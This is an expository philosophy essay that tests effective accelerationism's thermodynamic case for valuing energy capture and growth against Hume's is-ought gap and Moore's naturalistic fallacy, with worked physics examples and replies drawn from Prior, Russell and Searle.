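# The is-ought gap and the naturalistic fallacy as objections to thermodynamic accounts of value

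## Entropy, free energy and the claim built on them

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement, begun in 2022, that urges faster technological growth, above all in artificial intelligence. It justifies this partly from thermodynamics, the physics of heat, work and energy. Its founders hold that physics favours futures in which matter captures and uses up more energy, and that people should help bring those futures about.

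A thermodynamic value claim is any claim that a future or an act is better because it produces more entropy, captures more free energy or follows a thermodynamic tendency. Two philosophical objections to such claims predate e/acc. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, observed that premises about what is the case do not by themselves support a conclusion about what ought to be done, a problem now called the is-ought gap. G. E. Moore, an English philosopher writing at the start of the twentieth century, coined the term "naturalistic fallacy" for the mistake of defining "good" as some other property, such as being pleasant or more evolved. The strength of these objections depends on what e/acc is claiming, and its founders have claimed several things.

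### Who started e/acc

The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces the public start of the movement to May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, posted "Introducing effective accelerationism". Jezos has admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost" (a deliberately unserious provocation). The name was a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about the dangers of AI. Well-known investors, including Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, took up the cause anyway.

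On July 10, 2022, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which sets out in point form what they called a physics-first view of the movement. Bayeslord, a co-founder, has stayed anonymous. Forbes identified Jezos in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, whom Fortune (2023) describes as a former quantum computing engineer at Google.

Verdon means the physics literally. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he says he worked on black holes and then on quantum computers before deciding he had been looking at the wrong scales. He says quantum mechanics dominates at very small scales and gravity at very large ones, but thermodynamics matters most at the scales in between, which include proteins, liquids, gases and daily life. He started the anonymous account partly to try applying the same ideas to societies and economies.

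### A cup of coffee cooling in a room

A cup of coffee at 80 °C left in a room at 20 °C cools until it matches the room, and it does not warm up again by itself. Conservation of energy cannot explain this, because energy would also be conserved if the room gave the heat back. Entropy is the quantity that distinguishes the two directions.

A college textbook chapter, OpenStax's *15.6 Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, defines the change in a body's entropy as the heat that enters it in a reversible process divided by its absolute temperature, ΔS = Q/T, with a minus sign when heat leaves. When the first 1,000 joules leave the coffee, which is at 353 kelvin, its entropy falls by 1,000/353, or 2.83 joules per kelvin. The room, at 293 kelvin, gains 1,000/293, or 3.41, so the total rises by 0.58. The same heat changes entropy more at a lower temperature, so every flow of heat from hot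 to cold raises the total. A flow the other way would lower it, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Under that law, the total entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with anything else, stays the same or rises.

OpenStax's *15.7 Statistical Interpretation of Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* notes that the law, stated like that, describes "what happens rather than why it happens". The explanation comes from counting possible arrangements. Ten coin tosses can produce 1,024 equally likely sequences of heads and tails. Only one is all heads, while 252 contain five heads and five tails, so an even split turns up far more often. A cup of coffee holds something like 10²⁵ molecules, and there are vastly more ways to share out energy among the molecules of the cup and the room together than to keep the extra energy in the cup. Entropy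 measures the number of these microscopic arrangements (Ludwig Boltzmann's formula is S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is a constant). The second law is therefore probabilistic. A large system's entropy can fall but almost never does, because the system is "exceedingly likely", in the words of ComPADRE's *The 2nd Law of Thermodynamics*, to move towards the large-scale state that the most arrangements fit.

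The cooling has a cost. While the coffee was hot, a small engine could have run on the difference in temperature between cup and room. Once the two are equal, no engine can, although not one joule has gone missing. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, and the formula is

F = U − TS

where U is the system's internal energy, S its entropy and T the temperature, which for a cup in a room means the temperature of the room. Suppose the cup holds 250 grams. As it cools all the way, U drops by about 62,800 joules and S by about 195 joules per kelvin. The second term, TS, therefore drops by about 57,100 joules, and F by the remaining 5,700. Only about a tenth of the heat was ever available as work. That is still enough to lift a person of 70 kilograms some eight metres, and a cup left on a table lifts nobody.

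Instead, the free energy turned into heat and total entropy rose, which is called dissipation. According to OpenStax, the work lost equals the rise in total entropy multiplied by the lowest temperature available. For the cup, the rise is about 19.3 joules per kelvin, and multiplying that by 293 kelvin again gives roughly 5,700 joules.

Capturing free energy is different from dissipating it, but e/acc writers tend to mention the two together. A charged battery holds a good deal of free energy and dissipates very little. If it is short-circuited, it dissipates all of that energy as heat without doing any useful work. Someone who thinks more captured free energy is better would therefore prefer the charged battery, while someone who thinks more entropy is better would prefer the short-circuited one.

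The second law permits entropy to fall in one place as long as it rises by more somewhere else. Living things have much lower entropy than the substances they grow from, but the Earth takes in heat from the hot Sun and sends it out into cold space, and that flow produces far more entropy than life removes. The law therefore allows life, contrary to what creationists sometimes argue. Physics textbooks don't address whether the law also encourages life, but e/acc claims that it does.

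The movement relies on the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis of dissipative adaptation, which concerns matter that an outside source, such as light or a chemical fuel, keeps supplying with energy. England proposes that such matter can come to be arranged in ways that absorb and dissipate the energy well. If so, some lifelike behaviour might emerge from ordinary physics before there is anything for natural selection to work on. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* goes much further. According to the paper, the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy, and biological evolution, intelligence and capitalism are all instances of this process. England's hypothesis could be right even if Verdon and bayeslord's extension of it is wrong.

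E/acc also uses the Kardashev scale from astronomy, which measures how advanced a civilization is by how much energy it controls. Each level on the scale is a multiple of the one before.

### Describing and recommending

"The coffee will be cold in an hour" is a descriptive statement. It is about how things are or will be, and we can check it with a thermometer. "You ought to drink it while it is hot" is a normative statement, which is about what someone should do, what is good, or what there is reason to want. Temperature readings alone cannot establish it, since a person who prefers cold coffee can accept every reading and still decline the advice.

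Two kinds of sentence are easy to misclassify. "Most people value economic growth" is descriptive, even though it is about values, because a survey could confirm it without showing that growth is valuable. "If you want hot coffee, put a lid on the cup" sounds like a recommendation, but it mostly states a fact about lids, and it gives advice only to people who already want hot coffee.

The vocabulary of physics makes the line between fact and value harder to see, because some of its ordinary words can both describe and evaluate. A physicist who calls a process "favourable", such as rusting, means that it tends to happen. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* describes the spread of energy-consuming life as "more optimal", thermodynamically speaking, and the quotation marks in the original suggest that the founders noticed the difficulty. Verdon was less careful on the Lex Fridman Podcast,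 where he said that according to the laws of physics "the future is going to be better and grander statistically". "Grander" could be descriptive if it means larger and more energetic, but "better" is a value judgement, and the calculation for the coffee cup had no term for value.

A reader made the same point with a story in a comment below the *Notes*. Your mother has cancer. Her doctor says he could treat it but that doing so would be wrong, because it is the "will of the universe" that she die and the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body return to the ecosystem. He spends the rest of the appointment explaining nitrogen mineralization. The reader asks whether this argument is persuasive. It plainly is not, even if all of the doctor's chemistry is correct.

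The story is a fair criticism of one e/acc claim, but it doesn't answer all of them.

### Five uses of "physics favours growth"

People put that sentence to at least five kinds of work, and Verdon himself has at one time or another done all five.

The claim can be used to derive a duty. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* says that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" and help the underlying process along. Read as an argument, this moves from a tendency in nature to something people ought to do. The cancer story is an objection to this step. The conclusion follows only if someone adds a bridge premise, a statement of value such as "people ought to assist whatever the universe favours", and that premise has to be defended.

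Defining goodness avoids the doctor's error, because a definition makes no inference. In an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, published as Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, Verdon calls e/acc a framework built up from physics for "describing what is good, what is moral from first principles". If being good is the same thing as capturing free energy, there is no is-ought gap to cross, because a measurement of energy would already be a measurement of value. The definition still has to be the right one, which depends on whether people who argue about what is good have been arguing about free energy all along.

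The slogan "accelerate or die" is an example of a third use, prediction. Verdon told Manifold that accelerationists enjoy "a literal evolutionary advantage" because they build useful things, the world rewards them, and their ideas and genes spread, while people who hide in bunkers drop out of both the gene pool and the culture. This is a descriptive claim about which values will still have adherents later, and historians and demographers could gather evidence on it whatever they think of growth. By itself, it doesn't imply that anyone should adopt those values. A person can believe that her values will die out and still keep them, as adherents of many shrinking religions have done. The selection argument, which says that survival settles or replaces the question of which values are right, therefore needs support beyond this prediction.

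Sometimes the talk of physics mainly expresses an outlook. The *Notes* refer to "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process", and Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had set out to engineer a movement of "viral optimism about the future" at a time when pessimism was spreading online. Faith and optimism are attitudes, and showing that an attitude doesn't follow from the second law doesn't refute it. One can still ask whether the attitude fits the facts and how it affects the people who adopt it. On the second question, Verdon thinks that people who expect a better future make it more likely, and that people who dwell on doom make it less likely. This is an empirical claim about psychology, and thermodynamics provides no evidence for or against it.

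Verdon argues on Manifold that free energy capture is "a much better metric for the progress of civilization" than pleasure and pain, which he regards as noisy signals of whether an organism is likely to persist. He also applies the metric to careers, advising people to take the available option that moves civilization furthest up the Kardashev scale. A measure can be useful without being the thing that matters. Doctors take a patient's temperature because it can indicate infection, not because health consists of having a particular temperature. As a measure of progress, free energy capture should be tested like any other indicator, such as gross domestic product, by how closely it tracks what people care about and whether it continues to do so once they aim at it.

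Verdon moves between these uses quickly, often within one answer, so a critic can refute one and believe that all five have been refuted. Two hypothetical cases show that they depend on the physics in different ways. Suppose experiments showed that dissipative adaptation plays no part in the origin or spread of life. The derivation of a duty would lose its factual premise, and the forecast about values would lose some of its support, though not all, since competition between societies might favour growth for reasons unconnected with entropy. The definition of goodness would be unaffected, because what goodness is does not depend on which way matter tends to go. The measure would also be unaffected, since energy use could be a decent sign of prosperity even if England's theory were false. Now suppose instead that the physics in the *Notes* is entirely correct. The forecast would gain support,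 but the duty would still lack its bridge premise, and the definition would be no better supported than before.

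## The case that physics supplies a standard of value

Verdon and bayeslord make their case in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in a list of short points. In most of them, they present something familiar as a special case of the previous point.

### From the first cells to the stock market

The list starts with the origin of life, which Verdon and bayeslord attribute to dissipative adaptation, England's hypothesis about matter driven by an outside source of energy. On their account, such matter comes to take forms that use the energy they extract to preserve and copy themselves. They base this on work by the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks, who related how likely a process is to how much entropy it produces. In its simplest form the relation is

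P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

where the left side compares the probability of a process with that of the same process run in reverse, ΔS is the rise in total entropy and k is Boltzmann's constant. The exponent explains why the founders say the universe favours their futures "exponentially". When the first 1,000 joules leave the cup of coffee, ΔS is 0.58 joules per kelvin and ΔS/k is about 4 × 10²², so the heat is never going to flow back. A change that dissipates a lot of energy is hard to undo, and on England's hypothesis driven matter accumulates such changes. The equation alone doesn't compare two different futures, so the founders need the hypothesis as well.

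Two bacteria consume free energy twice as fast as one, so the founders conclude that thermodynamics favours whatever copies itself well, and that natural selection is one case of this. Some measurements are consistent with this view. In *The Beginning and the End* (2013), the philosopher Clément Vidal cites the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson's estimate that energy flows through each gram of a human body at about 20,000 ergs per second, compared with about 2 for each gram of the Sun.

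Natural selection takes many generations to fit a species to its surroundings, while an animal with a brain can adjust within hours. Verdon and bayeslord therefore treat intelligence as adaptation on a shorter timescale, since it lets an organism spot patterns that lead to food and other resources. They conjecture that consciousness appears once intelligence becomes large and complex enough.

The founders call firms and states meta-organisms, meaning groups of intelligent organisms. In a market, they compete for resources. A bakery that wastes fuel loses money, and a more efficient rival buys its ovens. Because resources keep moving to whoever uses them better, the founders call capitalism a form of intelligence, an idea they also find in Nick Land, the British philosopher behind the original accelerationism.

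Verdon and bayeslord base their political advice on a theorem by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher. According to the theorem, natural selection raises the average fitness of a population at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, which measures how widely its members differ. Suppose firms growing at 4% a year make up half of an economy and firms growing at 6% make up the rest. Average growth starts at 5% and rises as the faster firms come to dominate, at first by 0.01 percentage points a year. If half the economy doesn't grow at all and the other half grows at 10%, the average also starts at 5%, but at first it rises 25 times as fast. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that a society should let people try many things and let many of them fail. They expect central control to do worse, because planners rely on simple models of a chaotic system, see only part of it and receive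 reports that become less accurate as they pass up the hierarchy.

The last step is to recommend following the process and speeding it up. The *Notes* don't argue for this separately, but Verdon did on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023. He said the core thesis of e/acc is that the adaptive process that produced us "is good and we should keep it going", with free speech and free markets as means to that end. He added that people have something of a responsibility to extend life beyond the solar system, because "that's the process that brought us here".

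Once that premise is explicit, the case no longer depends on deriving a recommendation from equations alone. It still needs a reason to accept the premise, and owing one's existence to a process is a weak reason. For example, someone whose grandparents met because of a war has no duty to prolong wars.

### The 2026 restatement

Verdon offered a better reason in his interview with Hsu, which Manifold published in July 2026. He thinks most moral argument goes wrong because people argue in ordinary language, where a bad assumption is easy to hide. Even flawless reasoning from such an assumption can reach a false conclusion. He regards only the laws of physics as fundamental starting points.

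This is why Verdon doesn't treat suffering as basic. When some members of the rationalist community, which worries about the dangers of AI, ask him why he wants to maximize suffering, he asks what suffering is, since "from a physics standpoint, it's not even an objective thing". Physicists can measure a body's energy and temperature, but no equation of thermodynamics has a term for pain. Verdon is arguing against hedonic utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain. He objects that it would recommend slot machines, drugs and virtual-reality headsets. He regards pleasure and pain as only noisy signals of persistence, so he would rather measure persistence directly.

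He proposes asking how much energy a life form uses to maintain itself and how long it lasts. He calls the second quantity coherence time, a term from quantum computing for how long a quantum state survives before noise destroys it. Hsu illustrated the approach with visiting aliens. They would ignore an asteroid on its orbit or sunlight warming a planet, because such things happen anyway. They would notice cities and satellites, and on a later visit they would be far more impressed if the inhabitants were capturing half the energy of their sun. The aliens could judge this without knowing anything about what humans enjoy.

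The view's main attraction is its impartiality. Verdon describes every tribe and subculture as competing to persist, and he asks people to judge the competition as if they weren't part of it, without caring whether the competitors are biological. He compares critics who want a more human-centred ethics to people "yelling at Galileo" for moving the centre of astronomy from the Earth to the Sun. Astronomers had put the Earth at the centre partly because they lived on it, and Verdon thinks moral philosophers have put human feelings at the centre of ethics for a similar reason.

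But Verdon has no observation against human-centred ethics to match Galileo's observation of Venus. Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, which the old Earth-centred system could not explain. Verdon's examples, gambling and drug use, are things many people already distrust on ordinary human grounds. He also appeals to suffering himself in the same interview, telling people not to "cause unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future and warning that his opponents could create a regime that causes a lot of it.

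### More entropy, more energy or more time

A standard taken from physics should at least pick out one quantity. Verdon has named several.

| What to increase | Unit | Where he proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy produced | joules per kelvin | *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* |
| Free energy captured | joules | *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*; Manifold |
| Power in use (the Kardashev scale) | watts | Lex Fridman Podcast; Manifold |
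| Persistence of civilization | years | Manifold |
| Intelligence | watts × intelligence per watt | Manifold |

He can reply that these quantities rise together, because a civilization has to capture free energy to survive and produces entropy when it uses that energy. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) proposes a tighter link, in which nature favours whichever paths dissipate free energy fastest and this drives civilizations up the Kardashev scale. But quantities that usually rise together can still diverge, as height and weight do, and people most need a standard when they have to choose between them.

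Two civilizations that each use 1,000 terawatts of starlight have the same Kardashev rating. If one gives off its waste heat at 300 kelvin and the other at 30 kelvin, the colder one produces about ten times as much entropy.

Time makes the conflict worse. Suppose one civilization uses 1,000 terawatts and lasts 1,000 years, while another uses 20 terawatts, roughly what humanity uses now, and lasts 100,000 years. The first captures energy 50 times as fast, but the second captures twice as much in total. We can't use "capture more free energy" to choose between them until Verdon says whether he means the rate or the total.

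None of this takes account of what the energy is for. According to *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026), the scale gives a wasteful civilization the same rating as one that uses equal power for sophisticated computation. Vidal calculates that some dense stars that pull in gas from a companion can reach 65,000 ergs per second per gram or more, over three times Chaisson's figure for the human body. Vidal took seriously the possibility that such stars are alive, but when he wrote to Chaisson about it, Chaisson was sceptical and thought the high figures indicated explosiveness rather than constructive complexity.

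Near the end of the Manifold interview, Verdon gave a formula that does reward efficiency. He multiplied the power a civilization uses by the intelligence it gets per watt, and called getting more intelligence "the ultimate good". His company, Extropic, hopes to get 10,000 times more intelligence per watt from its chips. By this formula, that would be worth as much as using 10,000 times more energy. It would not raise humanity's position on the Kardashev scale, whereas using about 500 times more energy would make humanity a Type I civilization, by the calculation in *Physical AI* (2026). The formula is more plausible than a count of watts, but Verdon turned to physics because it offers objective measurements, and intelligence has no agreed physical unit.

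### Relatives outside the movement

An older form of thermodynamic ethics treats entropy as something to avoid. Vidal traces it to Wilhelm Ostwald, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, who wrote in 1912, "Waste not free energy; treasure it and make the best use of it." In 1979 Robert Freitas proposed that all living beings should act to minimize the total entropy of the universe. Vidal explains that on this view killing is wrong because it destroys an organization of trillions of cells, and burning a library is wrong because it destroys accumulated knowledge. Total entropy cannot fall, so in practice the advice must mean increasing it as little as possible.

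Freitas and the founders of e/acc would both want to capture more sunlight. Vidal quotes David Criswell's 1985 estimate that people in industrial countries used 20 kilowatts each, while the Sun sent 81 million gigawatts per person into deep space. That sunlight is waste that people should prevent under Freitas's principle, but free energy that life has yet to convert into entropy under the reasoning of the *Notes*. Both sides accept the same thermodynamics but disagree about whether more entropy is good, so thermodynamics cannot settle the question.

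Vidal finds such principles too general to guide action and looks to evolution for more detail. He thinks the ultimate good is for the evolutionary process to continue forever, if necessary by producing new universes when this one ends.

Vidal also answers the objection that facts cannot support values, which he calls the naturalistic fallacy, although he credits it to Hume rather than Moore. He compares the philosopher Herbert Spencer's 1851 argument that laws should not protect the poor, because nature weeds out the weak, with the argument that we should promote biodiversity because humans need it. Both go from a fact about nature to a recommendation, yet Vidal expects readers to reject the first and accept the second. He concludes that the real issue is "how to commit the naturalistic fallacy, not whether we can avoid ...". Every ethics has to draw on something, and he prefers science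 to common sense, introspection or revelation because he thinks only science could yield principles that reach beyond humanity.

This is a reasonable challenge, but his own examples suggest an answer. People accept the argument for biodiversity because they already believe human needs matter, and they reject Spencer's because they believe the needs of the poor matter too.

Vidal also claims less than Verdon. He says he isn't deducing absolute moral theorems from science, and he concedes that evolutionary strategies can serve any goal, good or bad. To choose a goal he needs an idea of progress, and he repeats the psychologist Steven Pinker's warning that a wise elephant might define progress as the lengthening of noses and then find that elephants are the most advanced species on Earth.

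The language of the *Notes* has a closer match in a paper from March 2026. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, count the growth of complex systems among the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe" and argue that halting AI would contradict the nature of life. Their practical advice is more cautious. Every joule a data centre consumes ends up as heat, and the Earth can radiate only so much heat into space. They write humanity's total heat output as

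total = baseline − waste that AI eliminates + AI's own consumption

At first AI saves more than it consumes, for example by planning better routes for cargo ships. Later, cheaper production raises demand, and AI can consume more than it saves. On the path that Zhu and Zhu call accelerationist, society uses all the savings to run more AI and stays as close as possible to the planet's heat limit. They reject this path because a solar flare or an unforeseen climate feedback could then push the planet over the limit. They recommend keeping total heat at or below the baseline, at least while computing stays on Earth.

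Zhu and Zhu's curves are illustrations, not forecasts fitted to data. They start from a physical imperative to grow but end by capping the heat that growth may produce, because they want civilization to survive. When energy use and persistence conflict, they choose persistence, and that choice doesn't follow from their account of what nature favours.

### The argument in numbered form

The version below takes free energy capture as the standard, since Verdon recommends it in both the *Notes* and the Manifold interview. A defender could use entropy or persistence instead, but would reach a different conclusion. The appeal to an impartial, measurable standard is Verdon's best reason for accepting that the process is good, so it comes just before that statement.

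1. Matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to take forms that capture more free energy and dissipate it.
2. Biological evolution, intelligence and capitalism are cases of this tendency, so if it continues, civilization will capture more and more free energy.
3. A standard of value should apply to every kind of being and should rest on something that physics can measure.
4. Free energy capture meets that condition, and pleasure and suffering do not.
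5. The process by which civilization captures more and more free energy is good, and people ought to keep it going.
6. Competition, experiment and new technology speed the process up, and central control slows it down.

Proponents conclude that people ought to favour competition, experiment and new technology over central control, and to judge futures by how much free energy civilization captures in them.

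## Hume's objection: no "ought" follows from physics alone

Hume made the objection in the last paragraph of book 3, part 1, section 1 of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, published in 1740. He reports that in every moral system he has read, the author starts by establishing that God exists or by making observations about human affairs, in sentences joined by "is" and "is not". Then suddenly every sentence contains "ought" or "ought not". Hume thinks this change is easy to miss but matters a great deal. Because "ought" expresses a new relation, he says the author should explain it and give a reason for what "seems altogether inconceivable", that it could be deduced from other relations that are entirely different.

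An example earlier in the same section shows what he meant. An oak drops an acorn, and the sapling grows until it overtops the parent tree and kills it. A man who murders his father stands in the same relation to him, since one gave life to the other and the other destroyed him. Yet nobody thinks the sapling did wrong. Hume treats the man's choice to kill as only a difference in causes. A will caused the man's act and "the laws of matter and motion" caused the sapling's, but the relation is the same. He concludes that the wrongness of murder is not one of the relations that a description of the events would include. Verdon and bayeslord's history of life is a much longer description of the same kind.

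Philosophers disagree about how much Hume was claiming. He says the deduction seems inconceivable and asks for an explanation, which is weaker than saying that no explanation could exist. Alasdair MacIntyre argued in 1959 that Hume can't have thought facts about what people need and want were irrelevant, because he based the rules of justice on them. Hume traced morality to the approval and disapproval people feel when they consider an act, and he didn't think it was an illusion. Facts do matter to what we ought to do. A doctor, for example, has to know whether a tumour is malignant before deciding how to treat it. Philosophers now use the name "Hume's law" for the narrower principle that purely descriptive premises never logically entail a normative conclusion.

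### Where the e/acc argument needs help

Most of the numbered argument is descriptive, and could be true or false as a matter of science. Premise 5, that the process is good and people ought to keep it going, is normative. Because the argument states this premise openly, it doesn't make the unexplained move from "is" to "ought" that Hume objected to. It makes that move only if Verdon offers the physics as proof of premise 5.

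The founders of e/acc came close to deriving an "ought" from physics alone when they recommended "leaning into the thermodynamic bias" towards greater and smarter civilizations without explaining why anyone should. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay about the physics behind e/acc, picks out this passage.

Premise 3, which requires an impartial standard that physics can measure, is too weak to fill the gap. It is already a claim about what standards should be like, so Hume's law doesn't prevent us from drawing normative conclusions from it. But mass and electric charge meet the requirement as well as free energy capture does. Someone who relied on premise 3 alone could just as well conclude that civilization ought to maximize its mass.

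Even if we settle on one quantity, we can't learn from measuring it whether more is better, as the disagreement between Freitas and the founders over entropy showed. The argument still lacks a premise connecting what physics favours with what is good.

### Logic and the tea-drinkers

In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior argued that Hume's law, taken strictly, is false. His own example began from the fact that tea-drinking is common in England, but any fact will do. Heat flows from hot coffee into a cold room. If a statement is true, then "either this statement or some other one" is true as well, so we can infer:

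Either heat flows from hot coffee into a cold room, or everyone ought to capture as much free energy as possible.

We can validly derive an "ought" from an "is" whether we classify this sentence as normative or descriptive. If we classify it as normative because it contains an "ought", then a normative conclusion has followed from a purely descriptive premise. If we classify it as descriptive, we can combine it with another descriptive premise, "Heat does not flow from hot coffee into a cold room", and conclude that everyone ought to capture as much free energy as possible.

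Neither argument would persuade anyone to do anything. The either-or sentence is true because of what the coffee does, so it gives us no duty. The longer argument does end in a duty, but one of its premises is that heat does not flow into the room, and anyone who accepts that premise must give up our only reason for believing the either-or sentence. Still, Prior's examples are valid, and a law of logic can't have exceptions, so defenders of Hume had to restate the law.

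Gillian Russell, a philosopher of logic, does this in *Barriers to Entailment* (2023). She compares Hume's law with other limits on inference that hardly anyone doubts, such as the principle that facts about particular things never entail a generalization. Prior's trick works there too. From "this swan is white", it follows that either this swan is white or all swans are white. Few people would conclude that we can establish a law about swans by looking at one of them, so the principle is sound but loosely stated.

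She asks which sentences could change from true to false when one thing varies and everything else stays fixed. "This swan is white" stays true however many swans we add, whereas "all swans are white" becomes false when we add a black one. For Hume's law, we keep the physical facts fixed and vary the norms. We can imagine two worlds with the same coffee, the same room and the same second law. In one, people ought to capture as much free energy as possible, and in the other they have no such duty. The sentence about heat is true in both worlds but the sentence about duty is true in only one, so the first cannot entail the second.

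The same test deals with Prior's either-or sentence. If heat flows from the coffee into the room, the sentence is true whatever the norms are, so it gives no guidance. If heat does not flow, its truth depends entirely on the norms. The longer argument uses the sentence in the case where heat does not flow, so its premises are not purely descriptive. E/acc needs a duty that stands on its own, not one offered as an alternative to a claim about coffee, and no set of purely physical premises entails such a duty.

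This result assumes that we can vary the norms while the physics stays the same. Someone who thinks "good" means free energy capture would deny that both worlds are possible, and logic alone can't refute that definition.

### Promises and laws of nature

In 1964 the American philosopher John Searle tried to derive an "ought" in a less artificial way, starting from a fact about what someone said. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." In normal circumstances, Jones has thereby promised to pay Smith five dollars. To promise is to place oneself under an obligation, so Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay and is therefore under one. Other things being equal, he ought to pay.

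He explained that promising, like chess, is an institution that exists because people follow certain rules. Some words can create an obligation only because promising has rules, just as a piece of carved wood can be in check only because chess has them. R. M. Hare, a British moral philosopher, replied that one of the rules of promising is that people ought to keep their promises. That rule is already a normative premise, and we accept it by taking part in the institution. A visiting anthropologist could report that Jones did what the local people call promising without agreeing that Jones owed Smith anything.

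Even if Searle was right, his argument doesn't help e/acc, because thermodynamics contains nothing like a promise. The rule about promises tells people what to do, so if Jones keeps the five dollars, he is at fault and the rule still stands. If a cup of coffee violated a law of physics by heating itself up in a cold room, it wouldn't be at fault. Physicists would look for a hidden heater, and if such things kept happening and they never found one, they would conclude that the law was false.

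Verdon comes closest to Searle when he appeals to the process that brought us here, which sounds like a call to repay a debt. But there is no debt to repay, because nobody borrowed anything from dissipative adaptation.

### "Ought" as a forecast

"The train ought to arrive at six" can be a forecast or a demand. A passenger who has read the timetable means that she expects the train at six. A manager may mean that the driver has a duty to get it there by then. If the train is late, the passenger changes her expectations, while the manager speaks to the driver. Thermodynamics supports many forecasts like the passenger's. When we use it to conclude that a cup of coffee ought to be cold by now, we mean that we expect the coffee to be cold, not that it has a duty to be.

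The two meanings are easy to confuse, and Verdon openly equates "ought" with "probable" in a Twitter thread. In the 2026 interview with Manifold, he says "we're gonna have to climb the Kardashev scale" and calls this our destiny. "Have to" could mean that the climb will happen anyway, that some further goal requires it, or that we are obliged to make it. He also says that nobody has the power to stop progress. If so, people can't have a duty to make progress happen, because a duty must concern something they could fail to do.

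Verdon partly accepts this. He says that technology will explore every path whatever people do, but that they can avoid harming themselves along the way. Yet he also holds that people's expectations help bring a future about, which he calls hyperstition. If he is right, the future is still open, and people need some reason to prefer one version of it.

Knowing about a bias is still useful. A gambler who discovers that a coin favours heads knows how to bet, but she hasn't learned which outcome to want. If her life depends on tails, she should look for another coin.

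Advice about betting, like the advice to put a lid on hot coffee, is what Immanuel Kant called a hypothetical imperative, which applies only to people who want a certain thing. Kant contrasted it with a categorical imperative, which applies to people regardless of what they want. Hume's law does not rule out hypothetical imperatives.

Much of what Verdon says works better as a hypothetical imperative. "If you wanna be part of the future, lean in," he tells Hsu, adding that people should use technology for the good of their family, company, clan or whatever else they want to persist. The advice needs evidence that leaning in works, and it applies only to listeners who want what Verdon assumes they want.

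Hsu described a listener with a different goal. She is attached to what he calls "this ape body", and for her, nothing could make up for the disappearance of humans. Verdon replied that there is always a trade-off. A species that stays the same while its environment changes becomes less fit and eventually dies out, but one that changes quickly has less and less in common with what it was. He expects some people to alter their genes, others to merge with machines, and some machines to carry on with no connection to humans. By his own account, then, this listener risks losing what she cares about whether or not she accelerates. He can tell her that her goal is hard to achieve, but he can't use a hypothetical imperative to give her a different one.

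### Three premises that would bridge the gap

A duty that also applied to her would need a bridge premise. A reader's comment below *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* describes a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer, and this case is a good test of possible bridge premises.

The simplest premise is that people ought to do what is probable. Suppose that four in ten patients with this cancer survive without treatment, and seven in ten survive with it. The woman will probably die if the doctor does nothing and probably live if he treats her. Each choice makes its own result probable, so the premise can't help him choose. He could look instead at what doctors in his position usually do, but then he would be following custom. In a hospital where most doctors neglected their patients, he would have a duty to neglect his.

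A premise closer to the *Notes* is that people ought to promote what the universe favours. The doctor believes he is doing that, since bodies decay and their nitrogen returns to the soil. Another reader pointed out that the same reasoning would count against vaccines, because the most virulent viruses spread best, and in favour of demolishing tall buildings, because gravity pulls things down. Someone defending the founders answered that they want to expand life, meaning matter that captures free energy to preserve itself, rather than have people let nature take its course, and that a virus that wiped out humanity would set life back.

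This is a fairer reading of the *Notes*, and it gives the doctor a reason to treat his patient, though an odd one. A tumour also takes in energy to preserve and copy itself, often absorbing so much sugar that a scan can locate it by its uptake. On this reading, the doctor has to side with the woman against the tumour because she will contribute more to capturing energy in the long run. If she is retired, and her treatment will use more resources than she can help to produce, he may have to side against her.

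With this answer, the defender also gives up the original idea that an "ought" follows from physics alone. Decay, infection and falling are as much a part of how the universe behaves as growth is, so anyone who says we should promote growth must have some other reason for choosing it.

The last candidate is that people ought to keep life and mind going. Many opponents of e/acc and most doctors would accept this. It implies that this doctor ought to treat his patient only if it covers each person's life. Life and mind as a whole will continue without her, so a duty to preserve only the whole gives him no reason to treat her.

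Once e/acc relies on this premise, physics can only provide information about means. Whether acceleration is a good means is an open question, and two readers of the *Notes* disagreed about it. One thought that humanity could spend a thousand years deciding what to do about AI, because even that delay would do less harm than a fraction of a percent chance of getting it irreversibly wrong. The other replied that another disaster might destroy civilization in the meantime.

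The dispute depends on the probabilities of different disasters. Suppose that rushing carries a 1% risk of ending everything and that a thousand years of care would remove that risk, but the delay would leave civilization exposed to another disaster that faster growth would have prevented. If the chance of that other disaster is 1 in 10,000 each year, the risk over the thousand years is about 9.5%, and rushing is safer. If the annual chance is one in a million, the risk is about 0.1%, and waiting is safer. Both readers can accept the premise and all of thermodynamics and still disagree, because the second law doesn't give the probability of either disaster.

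### What Verdon says when pressed

Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI safety company Conjecture, put Hume's objection to Verdon in a three-hour debate. The podcast episode, ML Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), has a chapter of about ten minutes called "Is vs ought". One viewer, who admitted that the conversation was chaotic, paraphrased an exchange in *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*. In this account, Verdon asked how Leahy's values could be anything other than growth, and Leahy said that he liked puppies, happiness and friendship. Verdon said that he liked friendship because evolution had hard-coded it into humans, and Leahy accused him of mixing up "is" and "ought".

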